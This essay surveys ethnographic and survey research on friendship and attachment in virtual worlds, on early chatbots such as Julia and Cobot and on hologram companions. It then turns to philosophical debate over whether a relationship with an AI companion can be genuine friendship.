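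**People meet again in the same place.** Friendships in virtual worlds depend on people running into each other, which is easier when they have somewhere to go. In LambdaMOO they went to the living room, which was almost always full of people chatting, and in Second Life they often went to someone's house. World of Warcraft plays a small sound when a friend logs in, so players know who is around. Places can also preserve a trace of someone who has left. Mr. Bungle's user came back to LambdaMOO under a new name, built himself a treehouse and then stopped logging in. Dibbell kept visiting the treehouse, where the room's description still listed the character as present but asleep. All of the ethnographies support this step, and it's hard to imagine a bond forming without it. But it clearly isn't enough on its own, since Nardi wasn't happy in her first guild.

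**Needing the other person for a task.** Nardi describes an hour she spent with Delbarth, a stranger she met outside a cave because both were hunting the same monsters. They joined forces, and she healed him while he fought. He finished his quest first but offered to keep going, and they continued together. They talked almost entirely about the fighting until he said he had to stop because his wife was getting impatient. He thanked Nardi and said he could not have done it alone. A raid works the same way on a larger scale. A priest like Nardi's has to keep the heavily armoured fighters alive, because if they die, the rest of the group almost certainly will too. When everybody has died four times and the group succeeds on the fifth attempt, they have something to celebrate together.

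The evidence for this step is strong in games. Pace and his colleagues found it in players' memories, and Nardi saw it as it happened. But people also fell in love in Second Life and LambdaMOO without fighting through dungeons together, so shared tasks speed up attachment but aren't essential to it. Needing someone for an hour usually leads only to a pleasant hour, and Nardi doesn't suggest that she and Delbarth became friends. It takes many such hours with the same person before either would notice the other's absence.

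**Confiding from behind an avatar.** People sometimes reveal more when the other person can't see them. The communication researcher Joseph Walther argued in the 1990s that online relationships could become more intimate than face-to-face ones, because people choose what to show and their partners assume the best about the rest. For the ethnography *The Ambivalences of Virtual Love* (2025), Leo-Liu did fieldwork from March 2022 to June 2024 in VRChat, a virtual world where people mostly speak aloud, often wearing headsets. Of his 78 interviews, 30 dealt closely with intimacy. Tim, a 23-year-old student who had lived alone in Tokyo during the pandemic, called VRChat an ideal middle stage because he could talk to people while staying anonymous behind an avatar. He said talking to people offline had since become easier. Eureka, a 21-year-old trans woman, kept her microphone off at first, then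 gradually began to speak and make friends, and gained the confidence to lead a student club.

Both of them had limited distance. Listeners could hear Tim's voice and respond, but couldn't see his face or find out his name. This partial distance may be more helpful than complete anonymity, which also made it easy for Mr. Bungle to be cruel. The evidence for this step is reasonable but mostly self-reported, and someone who opened up in VRChat and regretted it may have left before a researcher could interview them. In Scarlet Raven, distance led to little public confession. Members kept personal matters for private messages, and presumably for people they already trusted.

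**Having a reputation and a shared past.** Once others know a character, its user has something to lose. Dibbell uses this to explain how newcomers to LambdaMOO grow up, and the aftermath of the Bungle case partly supports him. Mr. Bungle was deleted, but his user needed only a new internet account to register again, and he returned as the better-groomed Dr. Jest. Residents recognised him anyway, partly by his manner and partly because he kept stuffing people into a jar that contained a tiny Mr. Bungle. A petition to delete Dr. Jest quickly gathered 52 signatures. The persona and people's opinion of it had both survived the loss of its name and account, though residents might never have known who he was if he had behaved differently.

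A good reputation can also follow people. Loro could get Nardi into the guild Scarlet Raven because he remembered playing with her and its officers trusted his word. When the guild first killed the monster the Lurker Below, members took a group picture around its body to post on their website. Windsong, a member who often wrote on the site, explained that he had stopped buying other games because what he did in World of Warcraft lasted and he could share it. He no longer saw the point of winning better armour in a game he played alone. There is good evidence, from both games and social worlds, that reputation changes how people behave. It is plausible that shared memories deepen a particular friendship, and this fits what Windsong said, but none of these studies compared friends who had such memories with friends who didn't.

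**Marking the bond with a ritual.** A Second Life wedding makes clear to the couple and everyone they know that certain expectations now apply. A nightly bedtime story can do something similar for two people. *What Dreams May Come*, a doctoral thesis by Corts (2014), treats ritual performance in Second Life as a way of legitimising the identities of individuals and communities. Funerals mark relationships that have ended. In 2006, World of Warcraft players gathered inside the game to mourn a player who had died offline. A rival guild attacked the unarmed mourners, killed their characters and put a video of it online. The server's rules allowed players to attack each other, so the attackers could say they were merely playing the game. Many other players were appalled, which suggests that they saw the gathering as more than a game.

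It is well established that virtual worlds have rituals, but how those rituals affect relationships is much less clear. Couples who hold a wedding are presumably committed already, so to show that the wedding strengthened their bond, a researcher would have to follow similar couples who did and didn't have one. No ethnographer of virtual worlds appears to have done that.

**Other people treat the relationship as real.** A person who cries over something that happened in a text world may feel foolish until somebody else takes it seriously. Within a day of legba's request, dozens of people had told her they took what happened to her seriously. They argued at length about the punishment, but almost nobody at the meeting was willing to say that nothing had happened. An offline husband or wife who agrees to keep a sealed envelope also acknowledges the virtual marriage, which is unusual because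 that marriage could easily offend them. Dibbell's change of mind suggests that newcomers learn from other residents to take these things seriously. They taught him what a person could lose in LambdaMOO before he had lost anything there himself.

Witnesses are the least tested of the six. Dibbell's case is the clearest example, but he was a writer who had become fascinated by the subject, so he might have come to the same view alone. People also have secret affairs that feel entirely real to them. A fair guess is that witnesses matter less for whether two people care about each other than for whether they can say so without embarrassment and what help they get if the relationship goes wrong.

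One couple's history fits much of this pattern. While queuing at a convention, Nardi met a woman who had come to know her husband through World of Warcraft. They played together casually, began talking in voice chat, arranged to meet although they lived on opposite sides of the country, then married and had a baby. The woman's father, who also played, was in the queue with her. Most friendships in virtual worlds have nothing like this much support. According to Savage Minds' *Ethnography of the Virtual*, Boellstorff says that most people who know each other in Second Life never meet offline.

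### What the ethnographers didn't see

That is also the reason Boellstorff gives for doing all of his research inside Second Life, and other anthropologists have criticised him for it. The reviewer who described the sealed envelopes, himself a researcher of World of Warcraft, accepted staying in-world as a method but objected to treating Second Life as a world complete in itself, because offline life kept turning up in the book. Residents played while drunk, met their Second Life friends in person or found that a disability mattered less to them in Second Life. The other Savage Minds reviewer said that if he were writing about pupils at a school, he would make a point of showing how their lives inside and outside school affected each other. In the book, Boellstorff kept his identity as a professor, while the residents were mostly just avatars.

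Boellstorff replies that the method should depend on the question. A researcher can study how a virtual world connects with offline life, as Taylor did, how people move between several virtual worlds, or what a single world is like for those who live in it. He considers all three legitimate and objects only to requiring every researcher to meet people in person. He points out that the anthropologist Clifford Geertz could write about Islam in Java without denying that there are Muslims elsewhere or that some Javanese travel to Mecca.

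This is a good defence of a study of culture, but it doesn't help us judge whether a relationship is good for the people in it. The woman who called her offline life her avatar's dream may have been joking at the start of a busy day with friends and a job she liked, or she may have had little to look forward to offline. An observer in Second Life would hear the same bedtime story in both cases, but only the second would be a reason to worry.

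Nardi's research fills part of this gap. She and her students visited players at home, in dormitories and in internet cafés, and she describes mostly active people. Members of Scarlet Raven went skiing, rafted down rivers and played in bands, and one had built a truck. But she never met any of these members in person. She learned about their hobbies from what they posted or told her online, where people are more likely to mention a rafting trip than a month spent at home. Leo-Liu also relied on what his informants told him about their improved social skills in VRChat, and he had no independent way of knowing whether their friends and families would agree.

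The ethnographers also met few of the people who gave up early or got hurt and left. This is a bigger problem for estimating how often bonds form than for explaining how they form, since the explanation has to come from studying people who formed them. But it makes it hard to tell which of the six things were necessary. Nardi had a stable place, people to play with and private messages in two disappointing guilds, yet formed no bond worth mentioning in either. She may have left too soon, or she may not have liked the people.

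In a better study, researchers would recruit several hundred newcomers on the day they first log in, record whom they meet and what they do together, and interview them again months later, including those who quit. The researchers would also need to ask someone who knows each newcomer offline how the newcomer is doing.

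## Attachment to avatars, game characters and early chatbots

Legba, Loro and Delbarth were each controlled by a person, so anyone who grew fond of these characters was fond of a real person. The closest precedents for AI companions are figures that no other person controls, such as a player's own avatar, a program that logs in like a player, or a character in a scripted game. People bonded with all of these well before large language models existed. Their experiences help show whether people have to believe a figure has a mind to become attached to it.

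### Four kinds of relationship with an avatar

Some players talk about their avatars much as they would about a friend, even though an avatar does only what its player makes it do. Jaime Banks, then a doctoral student at Colorado State University, interviewed 29 World of Warcraft players about their avatars for *Human-Technology Relationality and Self-Network Organization* (2013), and joined players in the game as part of the interviews.

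She compared how close the players felt to their avatars and whom they saw as being in charge. Being in charge can mean deciding what to do and taking responsibility for it, which Banks calls moral agency, or being able to carry it out, which she calls functional agency. In a game the two can come apart. A player may decide to heal a friend, but only the avatar has the spell. Some players left the deciding to the avatar as well, and saw themselves as merely pressing the buttons for it. Banks derived four types of relationship:

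- **Object.** The player feels little for the avatar, makes all the decisions and mostly wants to win. One player said he would carry on just the same if everybody in the game were a plain block.
- **Me.** The avatar is the player's own self in the game. The player is in charge and feels mild affection, of the kind people have for a favourite T-shirt. Company and routine are the main reasons to play.
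- **Symbiote.** Player and avatar seem to share control and influence each other, and the player feels fairly close to it. Colleen, who had severe social anxiety after childhood bullying, gave her avatar the outgoing personality she wanted and practised being sociable through it.
- **Social other.** The player feels very close to the avatar and treats it as a separate being with its own wishes and morals. These players tended to want an escape from everyday life.

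Heiko shows how far the last of these can go. He was curious how a quest involving torture would play out, but he didn't do it because his main avatar would have refused. He said another of his avatars had loved it. Dani, who had been in a physically abusive relationship, drew strength from her avatar's personality and could not shake "the feeling that he saved my life". Her avatar came close to being a secure base for her, although she had invented him.

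According to Banks, none of these players mistook their avatars for real people or thought an avatar could act entirely by itself. She suggests that they deliberately gave up some of their sense of control because it made the game more absorbing. Novelists do something similar when they complain that a character won't follow the plot.

### What the surveys found

Banks and the communication researcher Nicholas Bowman argued in *Close intimate playthings?* (2013) that real intimacy requires two separate parties, an idea they took from the family therapist Murray Bowen. If they are right, players who think of their avatar as themselves should care about it less than players who think of it as someone else.

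The two researchers later built a questionnaire that can check this. The PAX scale (for "player-avatar interaction") has four parts. Emotional investment covers statements such as "I would be heartbroken if I lost this avatar." Anthropomorphic autonomy is the belief that the avatar has its own thoughts and feelings, and a life that goes on after the player logs out. Suspension of disbelief is a misleading name, because this part measures whether the player pays attention to contradictions in the avatar's world; the researchers later renamed it "critical concern". Sense of control is the feeling that the avatar does what the player wants.

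The supplement *PAX Scale Development* gives average scores from a survey of players of many different MMORPGs, where 1 means "strongly disagree" and 7 means "strongly agree":

| Type of relationship | Emotional investment | Anthropomorphic autonomy | Suspension of disbelief | Sense of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 4.07 | 1.29 | 3.57 | 6.51 |
| Me | 5.62 | 1.78 | 4.47 | 6.48 |
| Symbiote | 5.96 | 3.31 | 4.86 | 5.80 |
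| Social other | 5.50 | 3.45 | 4.50 | 5.78 |

Players can care a great deal about an avatar without believing that it has a mind. "Me" players hardly credited their avatars with a mind, yet they were as emotionally invested as "other" players. (The small differences between the last three types are not statistically significant.) Even "other" players averaged below the midpoint of 4 on autonomy, so they leaned towards denying that the avatar had thoughts and feelings of its own. A second survey, of World of Warcraft players only, showed the same pattern on both measures.

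This is weaker evidence about AI companions than it first appears. "Me" players do have a mind to care about, their own, and would lose part of themselves if they lost the avatar. Nobody has that reason to grieve for a chatbot. The scale also covers love and loss but not seeking comfort, so it can't show attachment in the full sense. Players who said they connected with their avatar as they did with other humans tended to score higher on both emotional investment and autonomy, with a slightly stronger link to autonomy. Seeing a mind in the avatar may therefore affect whether the bond feels like one with a person more than it affects how much the player cares.

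Bowman and Banks, in *The [Object, Me, Symbiote, Other] in the Machine*, have since written that closeness is highest in "other" relationships, but the figures above do not show this. A revision to their scale may explain the difference. The version they adapted for robots includes an item on whether the user and the machine "have a close relationship", and a player who thinks "this avatar is me" could hardly say that about the avatar.

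Most players don't see their avatar as another being. Banks and Bowman (2015), in *From Toy and Tool to Partner and Person*, report that nearly 75% of the nearly 1,000 MMORPG players in their team's earlier surveys fell into the "object" or "me" categories. That share was lower in a later collection of 1,201 players of various games, described in *Some Assembly Required* (2021), where 33% chose "object", 23% "me", 27% "symbiote" and 16% "other". None of these were random samples, so the true shares among players are unknown.

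The evidence for a connection with escapism comes mostly from the interviews. In the World of Warcraft survey, players who saw more of a mind in their avatar were more likely to play for immersion, a motive that includes escapism along with role-play and exploration. In the broader survey, the link was weaker and could have been due to chance. Wanting to escape is not always a bad sign. Dani wanted to get away from an abusive boyfriend, and Heiko, a new father, mentioned dirty nappies.

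### Julia, a program among the players

Julia, a program written by Michael Mauldin of Carnegie Mellon University, could start conversations with players, which an avatar can't do with its own player. From January 1990 it logged in to TinyMUDs, text worlds used largely for socialising, just as human players did. *What's An Agent, Anyway?* (Foner, 1993) describes how Julia worked and how people treated it. Leonard Foner, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, normally avoided talking about software as if it were a person, but he called Julia "she" because its replies were so insistent that it was female.

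Julia had very little understanding of language. It compared each message with a long list of patterns, such as the words "are", "you" and "robot" in that order with any words in between. Mauldin had grouped different phrasings of the same question, and the program chose more or less at random from a few prepared replies for each group. When a player asked whether Julia was human, one of the answers was "Is the Pope Polish?" If nothing matched, Julia could give an excuse that a person might use, such as that the message had scrolled off the screen. A large part of the code detected and rebuffed sexual advances.

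Julia was also useful. It mapped the world (1,605 rooms in one TinyMUD) and gave directions to anyone who asked. It carried messages to players who were offline and reported when it had last seen someone. It kept a record of each player, including things they had said and how much play money they had given it. If a player attacked Julia, it ignored them for days unless they paid a bribe. Julia therefore had a recognisable persona and some stored history with each person, which are roughly what an AI companion has, though Julia's were much cruder.

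Foner's chapter *A sociological look at muds, Julia, and those who interact with her* includes Mauldin's log of a young man, renamed Barry, who spent 13 days in July 1992 trying to seduce the chatbot Julia. He repeatedly asked how Julia could type so fast. He also asked whether it was synthetic, decided it was real, and then changed his mind again. Most of Julia's replies put him off, but a few happened to sound encouraging, such as "I live for your approval." Foner couldn't decide whether Julia had passed a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human, or Barry had failed one. Barry at least half believed that Julia was a woman, but the log shows him pursuing her rather than being attached to her.

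Lara met Julia without knowing it was a bot. She took it for a dull person obsessed with ice hockey, the topic Mauldin had chosen for a Turing test competition. Lara felt compassion, wondered whether Julia had a disability and tried not to put it under stress, but she also started avoiding it. After Foner interviewed her about Julia, she went back, noticed that it kept repeating its questions and worked out that it was a bot. She then found it exciting and enjoyed testing it, but told Foner that she wouldn't try to become a bot's real friend, because it could not care about her in return. Believing that Julia was a person had made Lara kinder to it, but she liked talking to it more once she knew it was a bot.

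Leira, an experienced player and programmer, knew that Julia was a program. When Julia had been offline for months, she told Foner, "You know, I really miss her." He thought she meant it as people do about humans and pets, not as they might about a lost pair of pliers. Leira seems to have felt something like mild separation distress, whereas Foner once stayed out of a TinyMUD when Julia was offline only because he couldn't find his way around without it. Her remark shows that someone can miss a program while knowing what it is, but a single remark to a friend can't show how common this was.

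Other players also influenced how newcomers treated Julia. Foner's colleague Robyn already knew that Julia was a program, but about half the players she met in two or three hours warned her about it. Foner guesses that some wanted to keep her from wasting her feelings on a machine. Experienced residents of LambdaMOO had taught Dibbell to take what happened between characters seriously, while those in the TinyMUDs taught people not to get too involved with Julia. Someone who talks to an AI companion alone at home has no other users around to offer this kind of guidance.

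### Cobot in the living room

A few years later, researchers at AT&T put a program called Cobot into the LambdaMOO living room, where Mr. Bungle's attack had begun. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2000) report in *Cobot in LambdaMOO* that residents came to interact with it more than with any other user, human or artificial. They counted only interactions in the living room.

At first Cobot could answer only one or two questions, and about three in every thousand events in the room were directed at it. It also recorded who talked to, hugged or poked whom. After a month the researchers let residents ask about these records, including who behaved like them or how they ranked among a friend's favourite companions. Events directed at Cobot then rose to more than 50 per thousand, over twice the figure for the next most popular user. One resident joked that he could no longer play with a friend so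 much, because she evidently liked him less than he liked her. Another used Cobot to look for people similar to himself so he could start talking to them.

The totals measure attention and are weak evidence of affection. They include spitting and spanking as well as hugs, and presumably questions about statistics, since residents asked these by speaking to Cobot. A resident called Sparklebug snuggled with Cobot when it came back online and said she had missed it, but she had also worked hard to reach the top of its list of favourite playmates. Her greeting may have been partly for the benefit of the other people in the crowded room.

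All this happened even though residents knew Cobot was a program. They discussed it openly with one of its makers, who used the living room himself, and complained when they began to recognise its stock replies, but they still hugged it and expected a hug in return. The heaviest users liked it when Cobot initiated contact, so the researchers programmed it to greet them. That made it seem more sociable, but its popularity had risen most earlier, when it began telling people about each other.

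### Romance games and a hologram wife

Users met Julia and Cobot in the company of other people, whereas the player of a romance game usually meets the character alone. In LovePlus, which the Japanese company Konami released for a handheld console in 2009, the player courts one of three schoolgirls. The game continues after she agrees to go out with him, and it follows the console's clock, so the couple can have dates at particular times on particular days. Later that year a man who called himself Sal9000 held a wedding in Tokyo with one of the girls, Nene Anegasaki. Thousands of other players had bought the game with the same script for her, and anyone who replayed it could see that her lines were scripted.

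In November 2018 Akihiko Kondo, who worked in a school office, held a wedding with Hatsune Miku, a virtual singer. He lived with a version of her made by the company Gatebox, a small moving figure projected inside a glass capsule. According to Arab News' *Crazy in love?*, the figure woke him in the morning, switched on the lights when he messaged that he was on his way home, and told him when it was time for bed. Kondo said he loved "the whole concept" of Miku but had married "the Miku of my house". He evidently knew that she was fictional, since he spoke of her as a concept.

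A colleague's bullying had left Kondo depressed more than ten years earlier. He told the Pulitzer Center that Miku had "added color to my life", and that talking with her made him feel something and use different facial expressions. This suggests that even a device with a small range of responses can give some comfort, though his years of listening to her songs may have contributed as much to that comfort.

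The wedding is weaker evidence of attachment. Automaton's *Guy who married Hatsune Miku gives deeper insight* (2024) reports that Kondo also held it because it was legal, even though it made people uncomfortable. He has since founded an association to raise awareness of people who are attracted to fictional characters, so he has a public cause in addition to his own attachment. The South China Morning Post's *Japanese man marries hologram of virtual idol Hatsune Miku* reports that 3,700 people signed up when Gatebox invited them to register marriages to virtual characters. These registrations are also weak evidence, because filling in a form takes a few minutes and some people surely did it for fun.

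Kondo's later behaviour is more convincing. When Gatebox stopped supporting the software and the hologram no longer worked, he didn't switch to a different character that could still talk. Orato World's *Man enjoys years-long relationship with computer-generated hologram* (2024) describes him living with a life-size Miku doll. He accepted a new, silent body as long as it was Miku, which fits Ainsworth's point that an attachment figure is irreplaceable. A companion that exists only in one app is lost when the app stops working, unlike a character who also exists in songs, pictures and dolls.

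### An experiment on belief in a mind

Leira and Kondo became fond of something they knew to be artificial, but they may be unusual. Other people might need to perceive a mind in a program before they would consider it company. Banks, who has since moved on to AI companions and studied the shutdown of the Soulmate app, tested this with Li in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026). They recruited passers-by at places such as fairs, shops and a museum to chat for 15 minutes with a Replika companion named Jackie. Beforehand, half read that Jackie had a deep mind and emotions, and half read that it only simulated social behaviour and had no mind.

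Participants then rated Jackie's potential as a companion on two dimensions of a scale from *Measuring Machine Companionship* (Banks, 2025). Banks had developed the scale with 467 people who used AI companions. The first dimension is feeling in step with the companion and present with it, and the second is feeling inspired or improved by it. Most people were sceptical, with average ratings of 2.55 and 3.29 out of 7. Reading that Jackie had a mind raised the first rating somewhat but made no difference to the second.

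People who already believed AI could feel also saw more potential for being in step with Jackie, and those who believed it could think and plan saw more potential for Jackie to improve them. The experimenters didn't assign these beliefs, so something else about the people may explain both the beliefs and the potential they saw. The pattern for thinking and planning held only for people who already found their lives highly meaningful, which doesn't fit the common idea that lonely people persuade themselves that AI has a mind.

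Believing that a companion has a mind therefore seems to make people a little more open to it when they first meet, but may matter less once they know it well. Leira had first met Julia more than a year before Foner published his study. By then, Julia's usefulness, its jokes and Leira's own habits could all have given her reasons to miss it.

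## Whether a relationship with a persona is real

Leira missed Julia even though she knew Julia was a program. Whether their friendship was real depends on what "real" means. The question could be whether Leira really felt anything, whether Julia made a real difference to her life, or whether Julia was her friend in return.

The feelings are the easiest part of a relationship with a persona to establish as real. A person who cries over a character is sad, whatever produces the character. Feelings can rest on a mistake and still be real, as when someone grieves for a friend who turns out to be alive. The effects are real if the relationship changed something in the person's life. Whether they are good on balance is an empirical question that no definition of friendship can settle. Mutuality is harder to establish, because it requires two parties who care about each other and have a roughly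 correct idea of who the other is.

A relationship with a persona can involve real feelings and have real effects even when there is nobody on the other side. In *Placing the Virtual Body*, Boellstorff (2011) retells a story by the journalist Wagner James Au about CyFishy Traveler, a Second Life resident who created a second avatar after a painful break-up. She sometimes logged in as both avatars at once, and one day, when she felt low, she had them hug. The two avatars "started dating", and she sent herself the messages she wished a lover would send. She said it taught her to give herself the love she had been looking for in others. Another resident, Eshi Otawara, remade her avatar to look like her dead husband and took him on a tour of Second Life. She had thought of running him as a separate avatar beside her own, but she told Au the idea scared her because "it would be me and me" and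 not the two of them.

### "Joan" and the borrowed avatar

Two other cases are harder because the person typing was real but wasn't who others thought. *The Strange Case of the Electronic Lover* (Van Gelder, 1985) describes Joan Sue Greene, a celebrity on the "CB" channel of CompuServe, an early American network where strangers typed to each other live. Joan said she was a neuropsychologist in her late twenties and that a car crash had left her mute, disfigured and in a wheelchair. She was funny and extremely generous. Marti Cloutier, a 42-year-old with grown children, credited Joan with getting her to start college. Joan also sent her a list of sources for her first term paper, which was on multiple personalities. Janis Goodall, who had also been injured in a car accident, said Joan helped her accept that she was disabled. When a woman Van Gelder calls Laura was stuck in bed and couldn't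 reach her computer, Joan sent her a laptop.

A New York psychiatrist in his early fifties, whom Van Gelder calls Alex, invented Joan. A woman online had once mistaken him for a female psychiatrist, and her openness stunned him. Joan's injuries gave him an excuse never to speak on the phone or meet anyone. He later came online under his own name too, and as Joan he recommended himself to Goodall. He began an affair with Goodall and then, as Joan, asked her whether the sex was good.

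By one friend's estimate, at least 15 people were badly hurt when the truth came out in early 1985. Goodall wanted to jump off a bridge, and afterwards refused to see Alex. Cloutier felt as if Joan had died, but kept talking to Alex online and by phone. Laura met him and came to love him as an adopted brother instead of an adopted sister.

Much less is known about borrowed avatars. Savage Minds mentions, in a single line about *Coming of Age in Second Life*, that spouses took over their partners' avatars for a day and confused other residents. Suppose a resident chats that day with her friend's avatar while the friend's husband is at the keyboard. She is right about who her friend is, but she is talking to the husband. Joan's friends, by contrast, talked to the same man for up to two years and were wrong about who he was.

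### Virtual, actual and real

Boellstorff contrasts the virtual with the "actual" or physical, never with the "real". He explains that opposing virtual to real assumes that nothing online is real and that real life is free of technology. Residents of Second Life called their offline lives "real life", but Friend notes that Boellstorff avoids the phrase.

Boellstorff doesn't think everything online is real, but in *Rethinking digital anthropology* he separates whether something is real from whether it is digital or physical. A Halloween costume is physical but unreal, while learning a language or making a friend online is real. He briefly describes an example of such friends. In July 2004 he got talking with three Second Life residents, Karen, Robert and Timothy, who had met in an earlier virtual world called There and stayed friends after losing interest in it. They criticized There's rules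 and praised its vehicles, and Timothy said that meeting Karen was one of the nice parts.

The philosopher David Chalmers defends a stronger claim in his book *Reality+* (2022). *The ontology of virtual worlds* (Carrigan, 2022) summarises it as the view that virtual reality is genuine reality, but digital rather than physical. Chalmers argues that a virtual object is a pattern of data in a computer, which exists, has effects, and doesn't vanish when people stop believing in it. He considers events in virtual worlds real for similar reasons. But a virtual thing isn't always a real example of its kind. A virtual cat is not a cat, whereas a virtual calculator is a calculator, because being one only requires calculating.

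So Chalmers can show that Joan existed as a persona whose messages got Cloutier into college without showing that she was a friend. Similarly, nobody doubts that an AI companion's software exists or that it affects people. The dispute is over whether a virtual friend is really a friend, as a virtual calculator is really a calculator, or only a simulation of one, as a virtual cat is of a cat. Carrigan is also sceptical of Chalmers's claim that people could lead fully meaningful lives in virtual reality, though he doesn't think anyone should dismiss it lightly.

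### The argument for friendship in virtual worlds

The case for friendship between people who meet only online goes roughly like this:

1. Friends do things together, get to know each other and change each other.
2. Some people in virtual worlds do all of this with someone they have never met in person.
3. Therefore some people in virtual worlds are friends.

The argument depends on the assumption that friends also care about each other. This assumption is safe when both are human, because people can care about someone they have never met.

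Cocking and Matthews (2000), in *Unreal Friends?*, argue against the second premise. They think it is psychologically impossible for two people to become close friends from scratch through text alone, even if both are completely sincere. They leave open whether video would be enough, and they set aside frauds like Alex's, which they don't count as friendships.

Cocking and Matthews argue that friends have to interpret each other, and that much of what they interpret is involuntary. Philosophers disagree about whether friendship is special because you see your own character in someone else, trade secrets that leave you both vulnerable, or let the other person shape who you become, but Cocking and Matthews think their point holds on each of these accounts. If you have three deadlocks on your front door and consider them sensible, a friend who watches you fuss over them will realise that you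 are afraid. She may tease you about it, and in time you may come to see the locks as she does. Someone who knows you only by email will never hear about the fear, because you don't know you have it. You can also take your time over every email and leave out your envy or your meanness with money.

Cocking and Matthews argue that two friends couldn't solve this problem by confessing everything, because people can't confess what they haven't noticed about themselves, and so much reporting would ruin the friendship it was meant to help. For example, rolling your eyes at a sarcastic remark can be playful, but that playfulness is lost if you type out a full account of your reaction.

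They are right that text leaves a lot out, but "impossible" is too strong. People also reveal themselves in writing. A CompuServe spokesman told Van Gelder that users caught impostors by their phrasing and habits of thought, although they were clearly slow to catch Joan. Van Gelder had also met four good online friends in person and found them much the same as they were online. Briggle adds in *Real friends* that face-to-face relationships can be constricting and insincere too. A man who has to keep up appearances at work may be more honest with a stranger on CompuServe than with a colleague.

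The philosopher Nicholas Munn of the University of Waikato gave a different reply in 2012. He accepted that chat and email can sustain a friendship but can't start one. He thought MMORPGs can start one because players do things together instead of only talking, and shared activity is central to how friendships form anywhere. This also helps with the problem of the deadlocks. When a forty-person raid keeps failing, the players learn who panics and who blames the healer, whether or not those people would have mentioned it.

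Munn's reply works well for World of Warcraft, but it makes shared activity more important than it seems to be elsewhere. *Virtually Friends*, which drew on 65 interviews with Second Life residents, found that friendships were common there and grew mainly out of frequent typed conversation, not necessarily out of shared activities or being in the same virtual place. The information that text leaves out would be weak grounds for Cocking and Matthews to answer that these residents, whom they don't know, only think they have friends.

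Munn has since defended a much looser account in *Good Friendships Improve Our Lives. But Can Virtual Friendships Be Good?*, written with Weijers. They point out that pen pals who never met were surely sometimes good friends. They define friendship as a relationship in which a clear majority of the interactions are positive and both parties have positive intentions towards each other, but they don't require complete honesty, since hardly any friendship has it.

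Joan is a problem for this definition. Goodall's friendship with Joan probably fails it, because Alex used Joan to collect confidences about himself. Cloutier's friendship passes easily. She recalled that Joan was always doing good things and never asked for anything back, and she didn't think Alex was malicious. But she also said that she might never have given him a chance if she had known he was a man. The result is even odder for the borrowed avatar. If the husband is kind and the chat goes well, then by this definition he and his wife's friend may be starting a friendship that only he knows about. A good definition should require friends to know the things about each other that would have made them walk away, though not everything.

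With that addition, the argument for virtual friendship succeeds. Karen and Timothy could be friends in the ordinary sense, and so could Nardi and the people she played with for two years.

### The same premises applied to an AI companion

People and AIs can do a surprising number of things together. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes Liv, an AI agent that Borges built on Anthropic's Claude during a ski holiday and added to group chats with his friends. Liv phoned a restaurant, corrected the hostess when she misheard the name, and booked a table in three minutes. Borges also argued with it from a chairlift about a calendar clash. By Munn's original standard, these shared activities are more like friendship than months of pure chat would be. But as far as anyone knows, Liv had no wish to go to dinner. Delbarth, by contrast, chose to stay and help Nardi after finishing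 his own quest, even though his wife was waiting.

The premise that both sides get to know each other is only partly true of AI companions. A companion with a memory can store a great deal about its user, including things the user reveals by accident over months of conversation. The user also learns the companion's habits, much as people in LambdaMOO came to recognise Cobot's stock replies. But any childhood the companion mentions is invented, as were Joan and her solo drive across Iceland. Laura pressed Joan about who she was and eventually reached Alex, who had a life of his own that she could get to know, whereas a user who presses a companion learns only the names of a model and a company.

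**Changing each other.** The user can change. Cocking and Matthews give the example of going to an art exhibition only because a friend likes art, and developing new interests as a result. An AI could prompt that just as well. The companion changes in a more limited way. New summaries go into its memory and alter its later replies, but the user can usually edit the persona if it becomes annoying, which they couldn't do with a stingy friend. *All the Lonely People* (Garofalo and Vecchione, 2025), based on interviews with people about using chatbots for emotional support, compares the chatbot to a talking mirror that can't surprise or challenge anyone beyond what the prompt allows. This goes a little too far, since Liv objected to its own maker's plans. Still, a user who dislikes being challenged can pick a companion that doesn't do it.

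These failures are all partial, and better software could repair some of them. The biggest difficulty is that the argument about people assumed, without saying so, that each side cares about the other. By Munn and Weijers' definition, for example, a companion would need positive intentions towards its user. A well-designed companion might have them if an intention is just a stable tendency to act for someone's benefit. But positive intentions may require caring how the person's life goes, and nobody has shown that any companion does.

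### What an AI risks or gives up

John Danaher, a legal philosopher at the University of Galway, thinks this difficulty is smaller than it looks. In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), he argues that we could reasonably consider robots our friends even by the most demanding standard, Aristotle's friendship of virtue, in which two people value each other's character and wish each other well for the other's own sake. Aristotle ranked friendships based only on usefulness or pleasure lower.

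In a piece for the IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of emerging technology, Danaher argues that if a robot acted as our human friends do for long enough, we would have the same grounds for believing that it cared about us. We can't look inside our human friends either, so we decide that they care from what he calls "certain consistent performances", meaning how they act over time. His opponents believe that friendship of this kind has to be mutual and authentic. They say that a robot has no inner life, so it has no interests or concerns of its own to share, and that its signs of affection are tricks the manufacturer built in.

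Joan's performance was consistent for about two years, so her friends had good reason to believe in her. They were wrong about who she was, but not necessarily about whether Alex, the person typing, cared. Alex apparently planned to let Joan die, then dropped the idea after seeing how upset people were when she was supposedly ill. Danaher could fairly say that his test detected real care in Alex, but the test can only show what was reasonable to believe at the time.

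A further objection is that an AI gives up nothing for its user. A friend who answers the phone at three in the morning loses sleep, and a friend who tells you a secret has to trust you with it. An AI companion doesn't need sleep and has no secrets. One of Borges's friends shared a photo of her baby in a group chat and was hurt when Liv didn't react. Borges and Gill point out that she hadn't realised the photo might now be in a memory that only Borges owned. She had risked her feelings and her child's privacy in an exchange where Liv risked nothing.

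People can care about someone without giving up much for them. A rich friend's present may be generous even though the money means nothing to them, and a retired neighbour with free afternoons can be a good friend. Sacrifice is important because it is evidence of caring. Anyone can type something kind, but people rarely give up sleep year after year for someone they don't care about. Danaher relies on behaviour as evidence, so he should be especially worried that an AI can't provide this kind.

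An AI's kindness also has a simpler explanation. Its makers trained it to be warm, and somebody wrote a persona description that called for warmth, so it would probably act this way whether or not it felt anything. With other people we have more evidence than their behaviour, because they have bodies and brains like ours and we know from our own case what feelings usually accompany such behaviour. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?* makes a related point against the philosopher Jecker, who also reasons from how AI behaves. A bed supports the person lying on it without being caring, and the dispute is about whether an AI has the inner features that caring requires.

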